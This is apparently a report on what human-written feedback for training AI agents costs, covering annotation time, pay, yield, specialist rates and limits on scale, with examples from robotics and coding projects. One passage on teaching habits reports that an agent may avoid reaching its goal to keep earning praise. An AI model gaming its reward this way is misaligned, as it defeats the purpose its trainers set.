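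This kind of agreement is only a rough guide to quality. If only one annotator notices a real error, the filter would remove the most useful comment. The risk is probably greatest for difficult material, where few people can spot the error. Wang and colleagues still keep some variety, since three annotators who give similar ratings may point out different problems.

After filtering, the dataset had comments on 81,642 responses. At Scheurer and colleagues' speed, with four annotators per response, these comments would have taken about 16,600 hours of work, not counting those on responses the researchers dropped. The real number is probably higher, because the comments average 438 characters (perhaps 75 words), several times the length of the comments on Reddit summaries, and annotators also had to check facts online or read code.

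Whether four annotators make a record four times as expensive depends on what counts as a record. Wang and colleagues used three comments on one response as three separate examples to train a model to write comments. If the aim is one reliable judgement per response, most of the writing is useful only for checking that judgement.

### What the checks throw away

A second group of annotators edited the responses to follow the comments. Wang and colleagues first removed responses that most annotators had rated perfectly helpful, which need no editing, or not helpful, which need a complete rewrite. Many of the early edits ignored the comments and followed the editor's own opinion. When the researchers looked into the disagreements, they found that the commenters were right much more often than the editors.

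The likely reason is how the work was set up. An editor who accepts that a response has a serious problem has to spend a long time fixing it, whereas a commenter only has to point it out. Deleting is also easier than writing, and the bad edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33. Some of these tasks had to be edited again, which raised the cost without producing more responses.

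Wang and colleagues used some of the bad edits by pairing them with good edits of the same 3,274 responses and training a model to tell them apart. They also had a language model compare each comment with the editor's summary of the changes, and removed comments that the editor had apparently ignored. The final set has 14,461 edited responses with an average of 2.3 comments each.

The annotators could look things up online but were not allowed to use language models, and both recruitment companies took steps to enforce the ban. The dataset was meant to teach a model to comment as people do. If annotators paste in a chatbot's answer, the buyer pays human wages for text that a model could have written for much less. The ban also keeps the buyer from saving time by letting annotators start from a model's draft.

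Wang and colleagues trained two models to edit responses, using the same edits but giving only one model the comments. The model without comments scored higher on a test of mostly easy requests (67.4 against 64.4) and lower on a test of hard requests (84.5 against 86.4), although the margins of error overlap on the hard test. This is weak evidence for spending the comment budget on hard requests, which also take the longest to comment on.

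Checking programs costs less than checking essays. Chen and colleagues kept a sample only if the annotator's comment was correct and the repair passed every test and changed less than half of the program. A computer can check both conditions on the repair at almost no cost. The researchers checked the comments themselves, and the $23 doesn't include that work.

### Directions and conversations in simulated buildings

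Data that connects language to movement has a further expense, because the annotator has to see what the agent would see. Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) collected this kind of data in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, for a dataset called Room-to-Room. They used panoramic photographs that another project had already taken of 90 real buildings. A program chose 7,189 routes, about 10 metres long on average, and three annotators per route wrote directions for a "smart robot". One set of directions sends the robot upstairs, then right and past the bathroom, to a spot beside the bed.

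Over 400 people spent about 1,600 hours producing 21,567 instructions. Each instruction averaged 29 words and took roughly 4.5 minutes, much of which must have gone into moving through the building and looking around. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, the whole set would cost $48,000, or about $2.20 per instruction. Each instruction is a separate record, so having three people describe each route triples the size of the dataset without raising the cost per record.

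The $2.20 excludes much of the cost. Anderson and colleagues also built the simulator, corrected its maps of the buildings by hand and ran several rounds of experiments with the annotators' screen. They accepted only workers in the United States with a good record on earlier jobs. Anyone collecting similar data for a new kind of environment, such as a warehouse, would have to pay for all of this again.

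*Room-Across-Room* (Ku, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) later collected 126,069 instructions in English, Hindi and Telugu. Annotators spoke each instruction while moving along the route, then typed out the recording. This took 458 seconds on average. The recordings lasted only about 60 seconds, and most of the time went into typing. *Room-Across-Room* already used speech recognition to match words to positions on the route. Today's speech recognition could probably do most of the typing as well, at least in English.

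To check an instruction, a second person tried to follow it, which took another 132 seconds and added 29% to the time. If this person got lost, a third person tried. If the third person failed too, someone wrote a new instruction for the route, someone tried to follow that one, and the researchers kept the best result. A route that needed all these steps took 1,312 seconds of work, compared with 590 for a route where the first attempt succeeded. Even if every first attempt had succeeded, the dataset would have taken about 20,700 hours, or more than ten years of full-time work for one person.

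This check is expensive, but it tests whether someone can use the words to get to the right place, which is what matters. Ku and colleagues also used it to collect demonstrations by recording how each follower moved, and annotators who had struggled with other people's bad directions learned to give better ones.

Conversations cost even more to collect. For *TEACh*, a dataset of household chores in a simulated home, Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues (2021) paired annotators to play a commander and a robot. The commander knew the task and could search for objects but couldn't touch anything. The robot could pick up, slice or pour things but had to ask what to do. They typed messages to each other until they had finished the task, such as making a salad. Because a person plays the robot, the sessions contain real mistakes and the remarks that corrected them, which few other sources offer.

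Padmakumar and colleagues spent $105,000 on 4,365 sessions, or $24 each. The pairs completed the task in 3,320 of them, which is 76%. (The paper gives 74.17%, which doesn't match its own counts.) They then dropped 273 of these, mainly because the simulator didn't play them back correctly. Divided among the 3,047 that remained, the total comes to about $34 per session. Successful sessions averaged about 14 messages of a few words each.

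Two people have to be online together for the whole session, so each minute of it requires two minutes of pay. The workers came through a company that paid considerably more than is usual on Mechanical Turk. If each worker earned $20 an hour and all of the $24 went to wages, it would cover a 36-minute session.

Many sessions failed for reasons unrelated to language, such as objects that were hard to see or place, broken connections, and players who stopped responding. Success was lowest for preparing breakfast, the longest task. Successful breakfast sessions took an average of 295 robot actions, compared with 52 for watering a plant. Longer tasks therefore raise the cost of the dataset because each session takes more time and fewer sessions are usable.

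Padmakumar and colleagues used only 1,482 of the sessions for training and reserved the rest for testing. Dividing the total cost by the training sessions alone gives about $71 per session. Most datasets need some test data, though a smaller share is often enough.

### Cheap demonstrations

Other kinds of training data can cost as much as language. *OPENCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected about 22,600 recordings of people doing tasks on their own computers, such as adding a table to a presentation. Annotators worked part-time over six months, completing around ten tasks an hour, and the recordings cost about $20,000 in total. The demonstrations averaged 18.6 steps and cost roughly $0.90 each, the same as a single comment in the MINT estimate.

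Wages explain part of the difference in cost. Each recording took 6 minutes and cost $0.90, or about $9 an hour, while the MINT estimate assumes about $34 an hour. A recording took twice as long as a comment on a Reddit summary. The $20,000 may also be incomplete, because the company Moonshot AI annotated about 5,000 of the recordings. If the total excludes its costs, the other recordings cost around $1.14 each, which is still cheap.

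The design of the project also kept the cost down. A program recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard in the background, so people could work as usual. They chose tasks they already knew how to do, from a list of about 200 applications and websites. Earlier projects had demanded recordings without a wrong step, but Wang and colleagues allowed mistakes, had a language model find them afterwards and skipped those steps in training. Each recording needed only one person, and about 94% of the uploads made it into the dataset.

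However, a model trained only on the recorded screens and human actions completed just 4.4% of the tasks in a standard test. Wang and colleagues found that the training data also needed a written explanation of the reasoning behind each step. A language model wrote these explanations, which make up most of the dataset's text, for about $0.60 per task. This brought the total cost to about $32,000.

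Demonstrations are cheap here because the annotator already has the equipment and the skill, which would not be the case with a robot arm. Commenting on a long recording could also cost as much as making one, since the annotator would have to watch all of it.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants 100,000 model responses with comments. A comment takes 182.5 seconds, as it did for Scheurer and colleagues. Assume that annotators cost $30 an hour, that four people comment on each response, and that 75% of the responses survive the checks. One comment costs

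$30 × 182.5 ÷ 3,600 = $1.52.

Four comments cost $6.08, and dividing by 0.75 gives $8.11 per usable response. The whole dataset costs about $811,000 before overheads and takes about 27,000 hours. If three of the four comments are good enough to train on, each of those three costs $2.70.

Doubling the pay, the time or the number of annotators would double the cost, and so would halving the yield. In practice, some of these factors vary far more than others. The next table changes one factor at a time, using the lowest and highest values from the projects in this section.

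| Factor | Low value | Cost per record | High value | Cost per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 96 seconds (Wang and colleagues, MINT) | $4.27 | 27 minutes (Chen and colleagues, including repair) | $72.00 |
| Hourly pay | $9 (Wang and colleagues, OpenCUA) | $2.43 | $51 (Chen and colleagues) | $13.79 |
| Annotators per item | 1 | $2.03 | 5 | $10.14 |
| Yield | 94% (Wang and colleagues, OpenCUA) | $6.47 | 70% (Padmakumar and colleagues) | $8.69 |

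Time per item affects the cost most, varying by a factor of 17. Part of that range comes from the repairs in the code samples, but even a plain comment can take 96 seconds in one project and over three minutes in another. Pay and the number of annotators each change the cost by a factor of five or six. Yield seems to matter little, but only because these projects all kept at least 70% of what they collected. If a project kept only a quarter of its items, each record would cost $24.

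In the table the low yield costs more than the high one, so its "high value" column shows the more expensive case.

The factors also tend to rise together. Hard material takes longer, and the people who can judge it charge more. Annotators also make more mistakes with it, so a careful buyer hires more of them for each item. At $23 a sample, with four annotators and a 75% yield, a code record would cost $123, and 100,000 records would cost $12.3 million. Chen and colleagues needed only one annotator per sample because a test can confirm a code repair, but no such test exists for comments on legal advice or essays.

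Overheads matter mostly for small datasets. Suppose recruiting annotators, writing instructions and building the software costs $50,000. That adds $0.50 per record to a dataset of 100,000 records, but it would add about $256 to each of the 195 records that Chen and colleagues kept. Scheurer and colleagues had overheads of this sort because they put candidates through a trial, selected 31 of them, read their comments and revised the instructions throughout the project. They spent $40,000 in total, or $8 for each of the 5,000 training posts. This paid for a comparison, a comment and an ideal summary for each post, and for people to judge the finished models.

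The number of records can affect the total cost more than anything else. The 195 code samples cost about $4,500 in pay and were enough to improve a model already trained on English and Python. At $30 an hour, the 126,069 spoken directions would cost about $620,000, although each would cost less than a quarter as much as a code sample.

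## What must the people who write feedback know?

Datasets of hard material cost more partly because their annotators have to know more. To write a useful comment, an annotator must know the task well enough to see what is wrong with an attempt. They must also know what the agent can perceive and do, which words it understands, and enough about teaching to pick the comment that will help most.

If a household robot puts a cast-iron pan in the dishwasher, where the pan will rust, a good comment would be "Cast iron rusts in the dishwasher, so leave those pans by the sink." A person who has never owned such a pan might see nothing wrong and say "Good job", which would encourage the robot to ruin the next one. A cook who doesn't know the robot might say "You can tell them by their weight", which the robot can't sense. Another cook might know the robot well but say only "Take that pan out." The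 robot would take it out and later put in a different cast-iron pan, because the comment gave it no reason to treat the two alike.

People can learn about the agent fairly quickly. In Martín-Urcelay and colleagues' grid experiment, a short list of tips that reflected what the agent could see and remember made the evaluators' comments far more useful. Such a list takes little work to write, though somebody has to write a new one when the agent changes.

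Teaching habits may be harder to change. According to the research that *Bridging the Gap* reviews, people who train agents tend to praise much more than they criticise, and this can lead an agent to avoid the goal they are teaching. If every step towards the goal earns praise and reaching it ends the session, the agent may earn more praise by never reaching it. People who judge a text on its own also tend to overrate it, because they don't think of better alternatives. Showing them several texts at once helps.

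### Teachers with different specialities

Neither tips nor better habits will enable someone to spot an error in a field they don't know. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, examined what happens when an agent learns from several teachers who each know only part of the task. Their simulated teachers compare pairs of attempts and don't write comments. A teacher prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 with probability

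exp(β × r₁) ÷ (exp(β × r₁) + exp(β × r₂)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the true rewards of the two attempts and β measures the teacher's reliability. Suppose the better attempt is worth 2 points more. A teacher with a β of 1 picks it 88% of the time. With a β of 0.1 the figure is 55%, hardly better than a coin toss.

The usual methods use one β for everyone. Daniels-Koch and Freedman let it depend on both the teacher and the pair of attempts. Each of their four teachers has a speciality where β peaks at 1, and β falls along a bell curve as the attempts become less like that speciality. They set the curves wide enough that, for any two similar attempts, at least one teacher is a good judge. Together, the teachers can therefore train a nearly optimal agent, provided the agent asks the right one. But if two attempts belong to different specialities, no teacher can compare them reliably.

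They trained agents in simulation on two tasks, which were to balance a pole on a moving cart and to make a two-legged figure walk. The maximum score on each is 1,000. The table gives the average and standard deviation over five runs.

| Who judges | Which pairs they judge | Pole on a cart | Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random teacher | Pairs whose ranking the agent is unsure of | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
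| The best teacher for the pair | The same | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| The best teacher for the pair | Pairs of similar attempts | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| The best teacher for the pair | A mixture of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

For the walking figure, asking the best teacher instead of a random one more than tripled the score. The gain on the cart is also large, but the runs varied so much that it could be due to chance. Choosing similar attempts keeps each comparison within one teacher's speciality, but attempts that are too alike may teach the agent little. This is probably why the cart did worse with them. The differences among the last three rows are small compared with the variation between runs.

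In the simulation, the program knew every teacher's β exactly. Nobody knows it exactly for real people, and Daniels-Koch and Freedman report that estimating it seemed hard in their first attempts. The simulated teachers also agreed on what a good attempt is, whereas groups of real experts may not. So the results show how much an agent can lose by ignoring differences in competence, but not how much of that loss a real project could recover.

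Uninformed feedback may be easier to catch in written comments, because a comment reveals some of its author's reasoning and another person can sometimes see that the reasoning is wrong. An uninformed comparison of two outputs looks exactly like a well-informed one.

### What people can teach without training

Sumers, Ho and colleagues, in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2021), found that ordinary people can teach an agent quite well in their own words. They recruited 208 people on Mechanical Turk and paired them to play a game. One player, the learner, steered a robot around a screen for eight seconds to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points each. Only the other player, the teacher, could see these values, and after each round the teacher sent the learner unrestricted written messages. The 104 pairs each played ten rounds, giving 1,040 rounds of feedback. Players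 earned $1.50 each plus a bonus of up to $1, so the feedback cost at most $520 before fees, or 50 cents a round.

The teachers praised or criticised in 63% of rounds ("Keep it up excellent"), described what was valuable in 34% ("I think Yellow is bad") and said what the learner should have done in only 6% ("Top left would have been better"). Some rounds contained more than one type. Teachers relied more on descriptions at the start and more on praise as the learners improved. Classroom teachers do this too, and educators call it scaffolding.

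Sumers and colleagues then built three artificial learners to take the human learner's place. The simplest one splits each message into remarks and estimates how positive or negative each remark is. It then decides what the remark is about. "Good job" is about the objects the robot has just collected, "top left" is about the objects in that corner, and "yellow" is about everything yellow. The learner assumes that

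sentiment = f · w + noise,

where w lists the value of each of the nine kinds of object and f says which kinds the remark is about, and in what proportions. It starts with an estimate of 0 for every kind. "The light-blue squares are high valued" has a sentiment of +13, which raises the estimate for blue squares to about 12.7. That is more than any object is really worth, but the learner only has to rank its options. The method is a form of linear regression, in which each remark is one more data point.

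A second learner adds two assumptions about how people talk. If a teacher just says "pink circles", the learner treats this as praise, and it lowers its estimate for any kind of object the teacher doesn't mention. The third learner is a small neural network that predicts the values directly from the messages and the robot's behaviour. The researchers trained it on 388 rounds from the human pairs, plus copies of those rounds with the colours and shapes swapped.

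In a live test, 148 new people each taught one of the three learners. The simple learner averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score over ten rounds, the network 35.0% and the learner with the extra assumptions 42.8%. Human learners had averaged 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their scores. So an agent that interprets ordinary remarks sensibly can learn from untrained people almost as well as a person does, at least in this game.

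The teachers also had reasonable instincts about teaching. They used descriptions most in the early rounds, when the learner knew least, and descriptions worked best when the researchers gave the second learner only one type of feedback at a time. It reached 58.2% with descriptions, 50.4% with praise and criticism, and 31.7% with remarks about what it should have done. However, some teachers misunderstood the game or sent irrelevant messages, and some learners ignored what their teachers wrote. The researchers left these pairs in the data.

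The screen showed the teachers what every object was worth, so the experiment doesn't show that people can teach tasks they don't understand. The experiment also moved much of the work of understanding the agent from the teachers to the researchers, who labelled 685 remarks by hand to train a program that recognises the type of feedback. They also wrote lists of synonyms so that "magenta" would count as pink, and rules that linked phrases such as "top left" to corners of the screen. The network needed no such lists, but it misread descriptions with a negative tone, such as remarks that a colour was bad, because few people in its training data had phrased things that way. A language model could now do most of this interpretation, but it still couldn't supply the values of the objects.

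### Experts, students, crowdworkers and a language model

The most relevant recent comparison of different groups of annotators on the same material concerns labels rather than written feedback. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, had four kinds of annotator label 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, annotators chose what a sentence was about (food, service, price and so on) and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the thing under review.

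Three crowdworkers, three students or five runs of a language model labelled each sentence, and a majority vote decided the labels. The language model was Gemma 3 27B, which is fairly small and now old, and it was given 30 labelled examples first. The expert was one doctoral student who checked and corrected existing labels. Donhauser and colleagues used each set of labels to train or prompt four systems per task, and tested the systems on 924 sentences that two experts had labelled. The scores below, out of 100, are averages over the four systems and reflect both how many labels a system found and how many it got right.

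| Source of the labels | Easier task | Harder task | Cost per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 82.1 | 57.0 | £0.41 for three people |
| Students | 82.2 | 61.4 | Course credit |
| Language model | 81.8 | 62.5 | At most about $0.0025 |
| Expert | 82.7 | 65.1 | Part of several hours' work on the whole set |

On the easier task, it made almost no difference who did the labelling. On the harder task, the expert's labels led to scores eight points higher than the crowdworkers' labels. The language model's labels came second, at less than a hundredth of the crowdworkers' cost. Using GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would raise the cost to about $0.36 per sentence and remove much of the saving.

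The test probably favours the expert annotator, because other experts labelled the test sentences under similar rules and the annotator had helped create the original labels. The crowdworkers marked too many words or split one phrase into several, mistakes that had little to do with restaurants. Two students misunderstood the instructions and recorded a neutral opinion on every topic that a sentence didn't mention. Clearer instructions and some practice might fix errors like these.

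Annotators choose labels from a list of possible answers, but they have to write comments without one. Someone who recognises a bad review when choosing from three options may still be unable to explain what is wrong with a legal argument. The cheap labels show only that some annotation needs no expert, and I would not expect the near-tie on the easier task to carry over to feedback on specialist work.

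### What specialists earn, and how many there are

AI developers now buy specialist knowledge on a large scale, often through intermediaries. Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits specialists for them, reports that it pays out $4 million a day and that its experts earn more than $95 an hour on average. The money is split among about 30,000 contractors, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 a day each, which is less than an hour and a half of work at the average rate, so most of them must work part-time or irregularly.

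Data Phoenix's *mercor raises 350m at 10b valuation*, a report on Mercor's 2025 funding round, already reported more than 30,000 contractors, who at the time received a total of $1.5 million a day at an average of $85 an hour. By these rough figures, Mercor went from buying about 18,000 hours of work a day to 42,000, with little change in the number of contractors.

Rates depend heavily on the field. Recruiters have offered up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Rates also depend on the buyer. In December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed median advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranging from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another. These are advertised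 rates, and the work they cover may differ a good deal.

Developers pay more than the specialists receive. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing The Information, reports that about two thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to contractors. An hour that earns a specialist $95 therefore costs the buyer about $143. If a comment takes 182.5 seconds, as it did for Scheurer and colleagues, it costs $7.22, compared with $1.52 at the $30 an hour assumed in the example above. A comment on specialist work probably takes longer.

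None of these figures is for written feedback alone. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a writer who wrote sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what a good answer should contain for one Mercor project. Each task took her several hours. In her next project, she assessed real conversations between users and a chatbot for tone and how well the chatbot had followed instructions. The first project produced demonstrations and standards. Only the second involved giving feedback, which consisted of judgements against set criteria and may have required little writing. Mercor's advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* is likewise for work producing questions, answers and evaluation materials, at $50 to $60 an hour.

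Other prices are for different kinds of data. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that Chinese developers pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for some records of real users' behaviour and around 10,000 yuan for a complete record of complex work across several programs. These records are closer to demonstrations than to comments. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites TIME's estimate that each major developer spends roughly $1 billion a year on training data made by people. This is the broadest figure, covering everything from simple labels to legal analysis.

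The supply of specialists has grown, and experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for online research and data work, according to PYMNTS. Some employers want more commitment than occasional work provides. Handshake AI employs about 800 experts full-time, 虎嗅网 reports. But bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find other jobs. Part of the supply may therefore depend on a weak job market, and specialists with plenty of other work will be harder to recruit at any of these rates.

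### Which tasks need a specialist

Paying several people to vote can sometimes replace a specialist. Of the two teachers in Daniels-Koch and Freedman's formula, one picks the better attempt 88% of the time and the other 55%. If teachers who are right 55% of the time make their mistakes independently, about 140 of them must vote to match the more accurate teacher. If they were right 70% of the time, seven would be enough. At $55 an hour each, seven generalists cost $385 an hour, slightly less than an attorney at $400, while 140 cost $7,700. So a specialist is worth the money when generalists are close to guessing, but may not be when they are usually right.

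However, voting only works for verdicts. Seven people who sense that something is wrong with a contract may be unable to name the clause that needs changing. They may also share the same misconception, in which case adding more people like them doesn't help.

For many tasks, the person giving feedback needs no special training. Owners know whether they prefer their robot to recharge in the living room, and most people can see whether a carrot is on a plate or whether a robot has stopped beside the right bed. For general preferences, *Bridging the Gap* recommends a diverse group of annotators, so that a model doesn't learn only the tastes of whoever was easiest to recruit. For high-stakes uses in particular fields, it recommends long-term work with experts.

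Programming is an intermediate case. A test can show that a program fails, but written feedback has to explain why, so the person who writes it must know how to program.

Feedback writers most need expertise when non-experts can't see an error and no quick test reveals it. This is often the case in law, medicine, finance and scientific research. Running code can reveal its errors, but a financial analysis has no equivalent test. 凤凰网 explains that this is why developers pay professionals to write down what good work in their fields looks like. Even in these fields, not every comment needs a specialist. Someone with medical training needs to check the dose in a letter that explains a prescription, but patients can better judge whether they can follow the letter.

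## How does reliance on human-written feedback limit scale and autonomy?

A specialist's comment may cost several dollars, but that matters little if an agent needs few comments or needs them only once. People may have to write feedback at three stages of an agent's lifecycle, and a shortage of people has a different effect at each stage.

| When | What the person does | What "less automation" means |
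|---|---|---|
| Before training | Writes grounding data, such as descriptions of recorded movements | Training can't start until the data exists, but the person can then leave |
| During training | Comments on the agent's attempts at a task | The agent learns only as fast as someone can comment |
| In use | Corrects the agent while it does the job | Someone has to watch every run |

Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi use "less automation" to refer to the dataset, which mostly concerns the time before training. Elsewhere in their survey, they also think an agent that already receives feedback should be free to accept or reject it and shouldn't depend on it too much. They argue that short, step-by-step instructions hinder autonomy, because an agent that is always told exactly what to do next never has to work it out.

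Human feedback is slow to write, which seriously limits how much an agent can learn from it. A simulated agent can make thousands of attempts overnight, but a person who takes three minutes to write a comment, as annotators did for Reddit summaries, writes about 160 in an eight-hour day. If the agent can learn only from attempts that someone has commented on, most of its attempts go unused.

### A robot that needed people at every point

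*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-armed robot that relied on people before training, during training and in use. Its three tasks were packing a pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag, making a bag of trail mix, and scrubbing gummy bears off a plate. Every four seconds, a high-level neural network used the camera images to choose a sentence, such as "pick up the sponge". A low-level network turned the sentence and the images into movements.

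To collect the base data, operators steered the robot remotely and announced each step before they carried it out. Speech recognition turned the recordings into text. This live narration replaced the usual method, in which someone watches the video afterwards and marks the start and end of every step. The operators pressed one foot pedal before an ordinary instruction and another before a correction. The correction pedal let the researchers find the movements that needed correcting and leave them out of training, because the robot might otherwise have learned to make those mistakes. For bag packing alone, the base data has 1,170 runs with 41,517 narrated steps, about 35 per run.

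Once the robot was working, a person who saw a mistake could say "stop" and then something like "move a bit to the left". The correction temporarily replaced the high-level network's choice. The system stored it with the camera images, starting two seconds before the interruption to allow for the person's reaction time. The researchers then retrained the high-level network on the corrections and the base data. They left the low-level network unchanged and repeated the cycle two or three times.

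| Task | Corrected steps collected | Compared with the base data | Gain with live corrections | Gain after retraining, with nobody correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing | 2,028 | 5% | 25 to 50 points | 20 to 45 points |
| Trail mix | 292 | 4% | 30 to 45 points | 15 to 20 points |
| Plate cleaning | 348 | 11% | 15 to 25 points | 15 to 25 points |

The gains are in percentage points, and each range covers the successive stages of a task. Each test had 20 trials, so the smallest gains may amount to only three more successes, which could be luck, but the larger gains for bag packing are hard to explain by luck.

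The base data already contained corrections, but the high-level network rarely issued any before retraining. After retraining, it issued corrections such as "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at a grasp, or "wiggle" when an object caught on the bag. Human corrections had taught the robot to correct itself, which reduced the need for more of them.

More corrections would probably not have improved the robot much. Even when a person chose its instructions, the robot was far from perfect, and after retraining it performed almost that well on its own. When a good instruction fails, the robot usually lacks the skill to carry it out, and Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from the low-level network. In their system, that means people would have to give more demonstrations by remote control, which is the most laborious part of the work.

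The operators who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics research, but they may not have been typical users. Such operators had also collected the demonstrations and probably had a good idea of what the robot could do.

### Why feedback goes out of date

Once an agent stops making a mistake, it has little more to learn from comments on that mistake. The agent then fails in other ways, and somebody has to comment on those failures.

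The bag-packing robot shows why people can't collect all the comments in advance. Before retraining, it got one item into the bag in 65% of trials, two items in 20% and all three in none. Someone watching without intervening would have seen it attempt the third item in at most a fifth of the trials, and so could have said little about that stage. As the robot gets better at the early stages, people can see more of its mistakes at the later ones. Live corrections speed this up, since a person can talk the robot past the first item and then see what it does with the second.

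Roboticists have long had the same problem with demonstrations, because a skilled operator's recordings contain few of the situations that a robot's mistakes lead to. A common remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is to let the robot act, have a person supply the right action in the situations it reaches, retrain it, and repeat. Shi and colleagues describe their method as a version of DAgger in which people supply sentences instead of movements.

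Grounding data can go out of date in the same way. While building the base data, the researchers trained a robot, watched it work, noted the corrections they wished they could give, and then recorded demonstrations of them. Without these examples, a useful correction like "use the sponge to open the bag wider" might have had no effect. The grounding data therefore depended partly on the robot's mistakes, and a robot that made different mistakes might have needed other examples.

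Changing the model has a similar effect. Chen and colleagues state that their method requires new feedback for each new pair of model and task, although they think training on one set of problems may also help with similar ones. One of the method's strengths is that it produces repairs for the kinds of bugs a particular model makes, but this also means that another model, which will make different bugs, needs new feedback.

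In *Enhancing Code Generation via Bidirectional Comment-Level Mutual Grounding*, Di and Zhang (2025) had four language models write programs for the same 306 problems. The strongest model failed on 99 and the weakest on 262. A comment about a line in one model's program often won't fit another model's program, which may have no such line. A team that switches models would have to collect most of its comments again, though it might need fewer if the new model is better.

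A change in the surroundings can also call for new feedback. After Kwon and colleagues moved the base of their robot arm, they wrote one correcting sentence for each ten-trial series that had gone badly. Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write, or 4 to 8 seconds per trial. One sentence was enough for a whole series because the robot kept missing its grasp in a similar way. In simulation, the robot also repeated its mistake when putting a bowl in a drawer, and one correction fixed 9 of 10 failures. Corrections helped least with closing the drawer, which went wrong differently each time.

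Old comments may still have some value as grounding data, because a comment on a faulty program, paired with the repair, shows how words correspond to changes in code even if no current model would make that mistake. Di and Zhang published their records partly to help others develop models that repair programs.

### Three rounds of feedback on code

Those records took so much work to produce that the researchers had to limit how many they collected. In their system, a model explains each line of a program in plain English. The user looks for an explanation that describes the wrong behaviour and rewrites it, and another model then rewrites the program from that line onwards. In one example, a function should add up the binary digits of a number N. The user changes the explanation "Convert N to a string" to say that N should first be converted to binary. The user doesn't have to know which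 Python functions do this.

Di and Zhang considered a large test of the system too expensive for a university because it would have required many developers. Instead, the first author played the user, with help from another programmer. Together they went through 738 failing programs, found the faulty lines and rewrote the explanations. They also checked each other's work, so each program took the time of two people. They repeated the process for programs that still failed only on problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, and stopped after three rounds, citing the "enormous manual effort".

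| Model | No feedback | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder | 16.5% | 26.2% | 31.1% | 34.1% |
| CodeGen | 29.9% | 41.5% | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| code-davinci-002 | 46.3% | 63.4% | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek Coder | 74.4% | 78.7% | 81.7% | 83.5% |

Each round of feedback helped every model, but by less than the round before. Calculating from the percentages, 88 of the 164 programs by code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, failed at first. The first round fixed 28 of them, the second fixed 7 and the third fixed 4. If the annotators reviewed every program that was still failing, they reviewed about three programs for each one fixed in the first round, nine in the second and 13 in the third. This increase is expected, because the programs left after each round are those that feedback has already failed to fix.

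The feedback repaired individual programs but did not train the models, so the next user with a similar problem would have to start from the beginning. In a separate trial, 12 programmers used the system on larger tasks, and ten succeeded. They took 14.7 minutes and 4.6 rounds of changes on average. With GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant, eight succeeded, and the average time was 16.4 minutes. The difference between ten and eight people is too small to show which tool is better, but both averages show how much of a person's time this kind of correction took.

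All these models are old, and current ones rarely fail on exercises as short as HumanEval's. People would still have to write feedback, but on the programs that current models get wrong, which take much longer to read.

### Counting the hours

A simple formula shows how the costs add up when an agent has many tasks to learn:

human hours = G + N × k × t.

G is the number of hours people spend on grounding data, N is the number of tasks, k is the number of comments each task needs, and t is the time per comment in hours. The following inputs are only illustrative, because they come from different projects and no real system combines them. Let G be 1,600 hours, which is what the directions for Room-to-Room took, and let each comment take 182.5 seconds, as for the Reddit summaries. The figure of 200 comments per task is an assumption. Each task then needs

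200 × 182.5 ÷ 3,600 = 10.1 hours

of commenting. A thousand tasks need about 10,100 hours, and the grounding data brings the total to roughly 11,700.

Grounding takes nearly all of the hours for a single task, half of them at about 158 tasks, and 14% at 1,000 tasks. G therefore matters most for a project that teaches an agent a handful of tasks, while k and t matter most for one with thousands.

If a language model took over 95% of the comments, people would write ten per task instead of 200, and their commenting time for 1,000 tasks would fall from 10,100 hours to about 500. With 10,000 hours of human time a year, the agent could then learn about 19,700 tasks instead of about 990, but no more than that, even if the automated comments were instant and free. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. To double the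 number of tasks in the same hours, the project would have to halve the number of comments people write per task or the time they spend on each.

The real saving would probably be smaller, because a sensible system would send people the cases that are hardest for the language model rather than a random 5%. If each of those takes ten minutes instead of three, people spend about 1,670 hours on 1,000 tasks, and automating 95% of the comments saves only 84% of the time.

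The assumption about k could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. *Yell At Your Robot* used between 292 and 2,028 corrected steps per task, though a spoken correction is much quicker to give than a written one. Chen and colleagues used 122 pieces of feedback, each on a different programming problem, and their model also improved on problems that nobody had commented on. If an agent generalises well enough, one comment can help with many tasks, and N × k grows more slowly than N.

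### Later systems that need less from people

Several later projects have tried to reduce one or another of these terms. One target was the base data, because the robot in *Yell At Your Robot* could use corrections only after custom data collection and training, as *A Few Words Go a Long Way* points out. *Hi Robot* (Shi, Ichter and colleagues, 2025) adds that the earlier robot could handle only one overall request and the kinds of corrections that people had put into its data.

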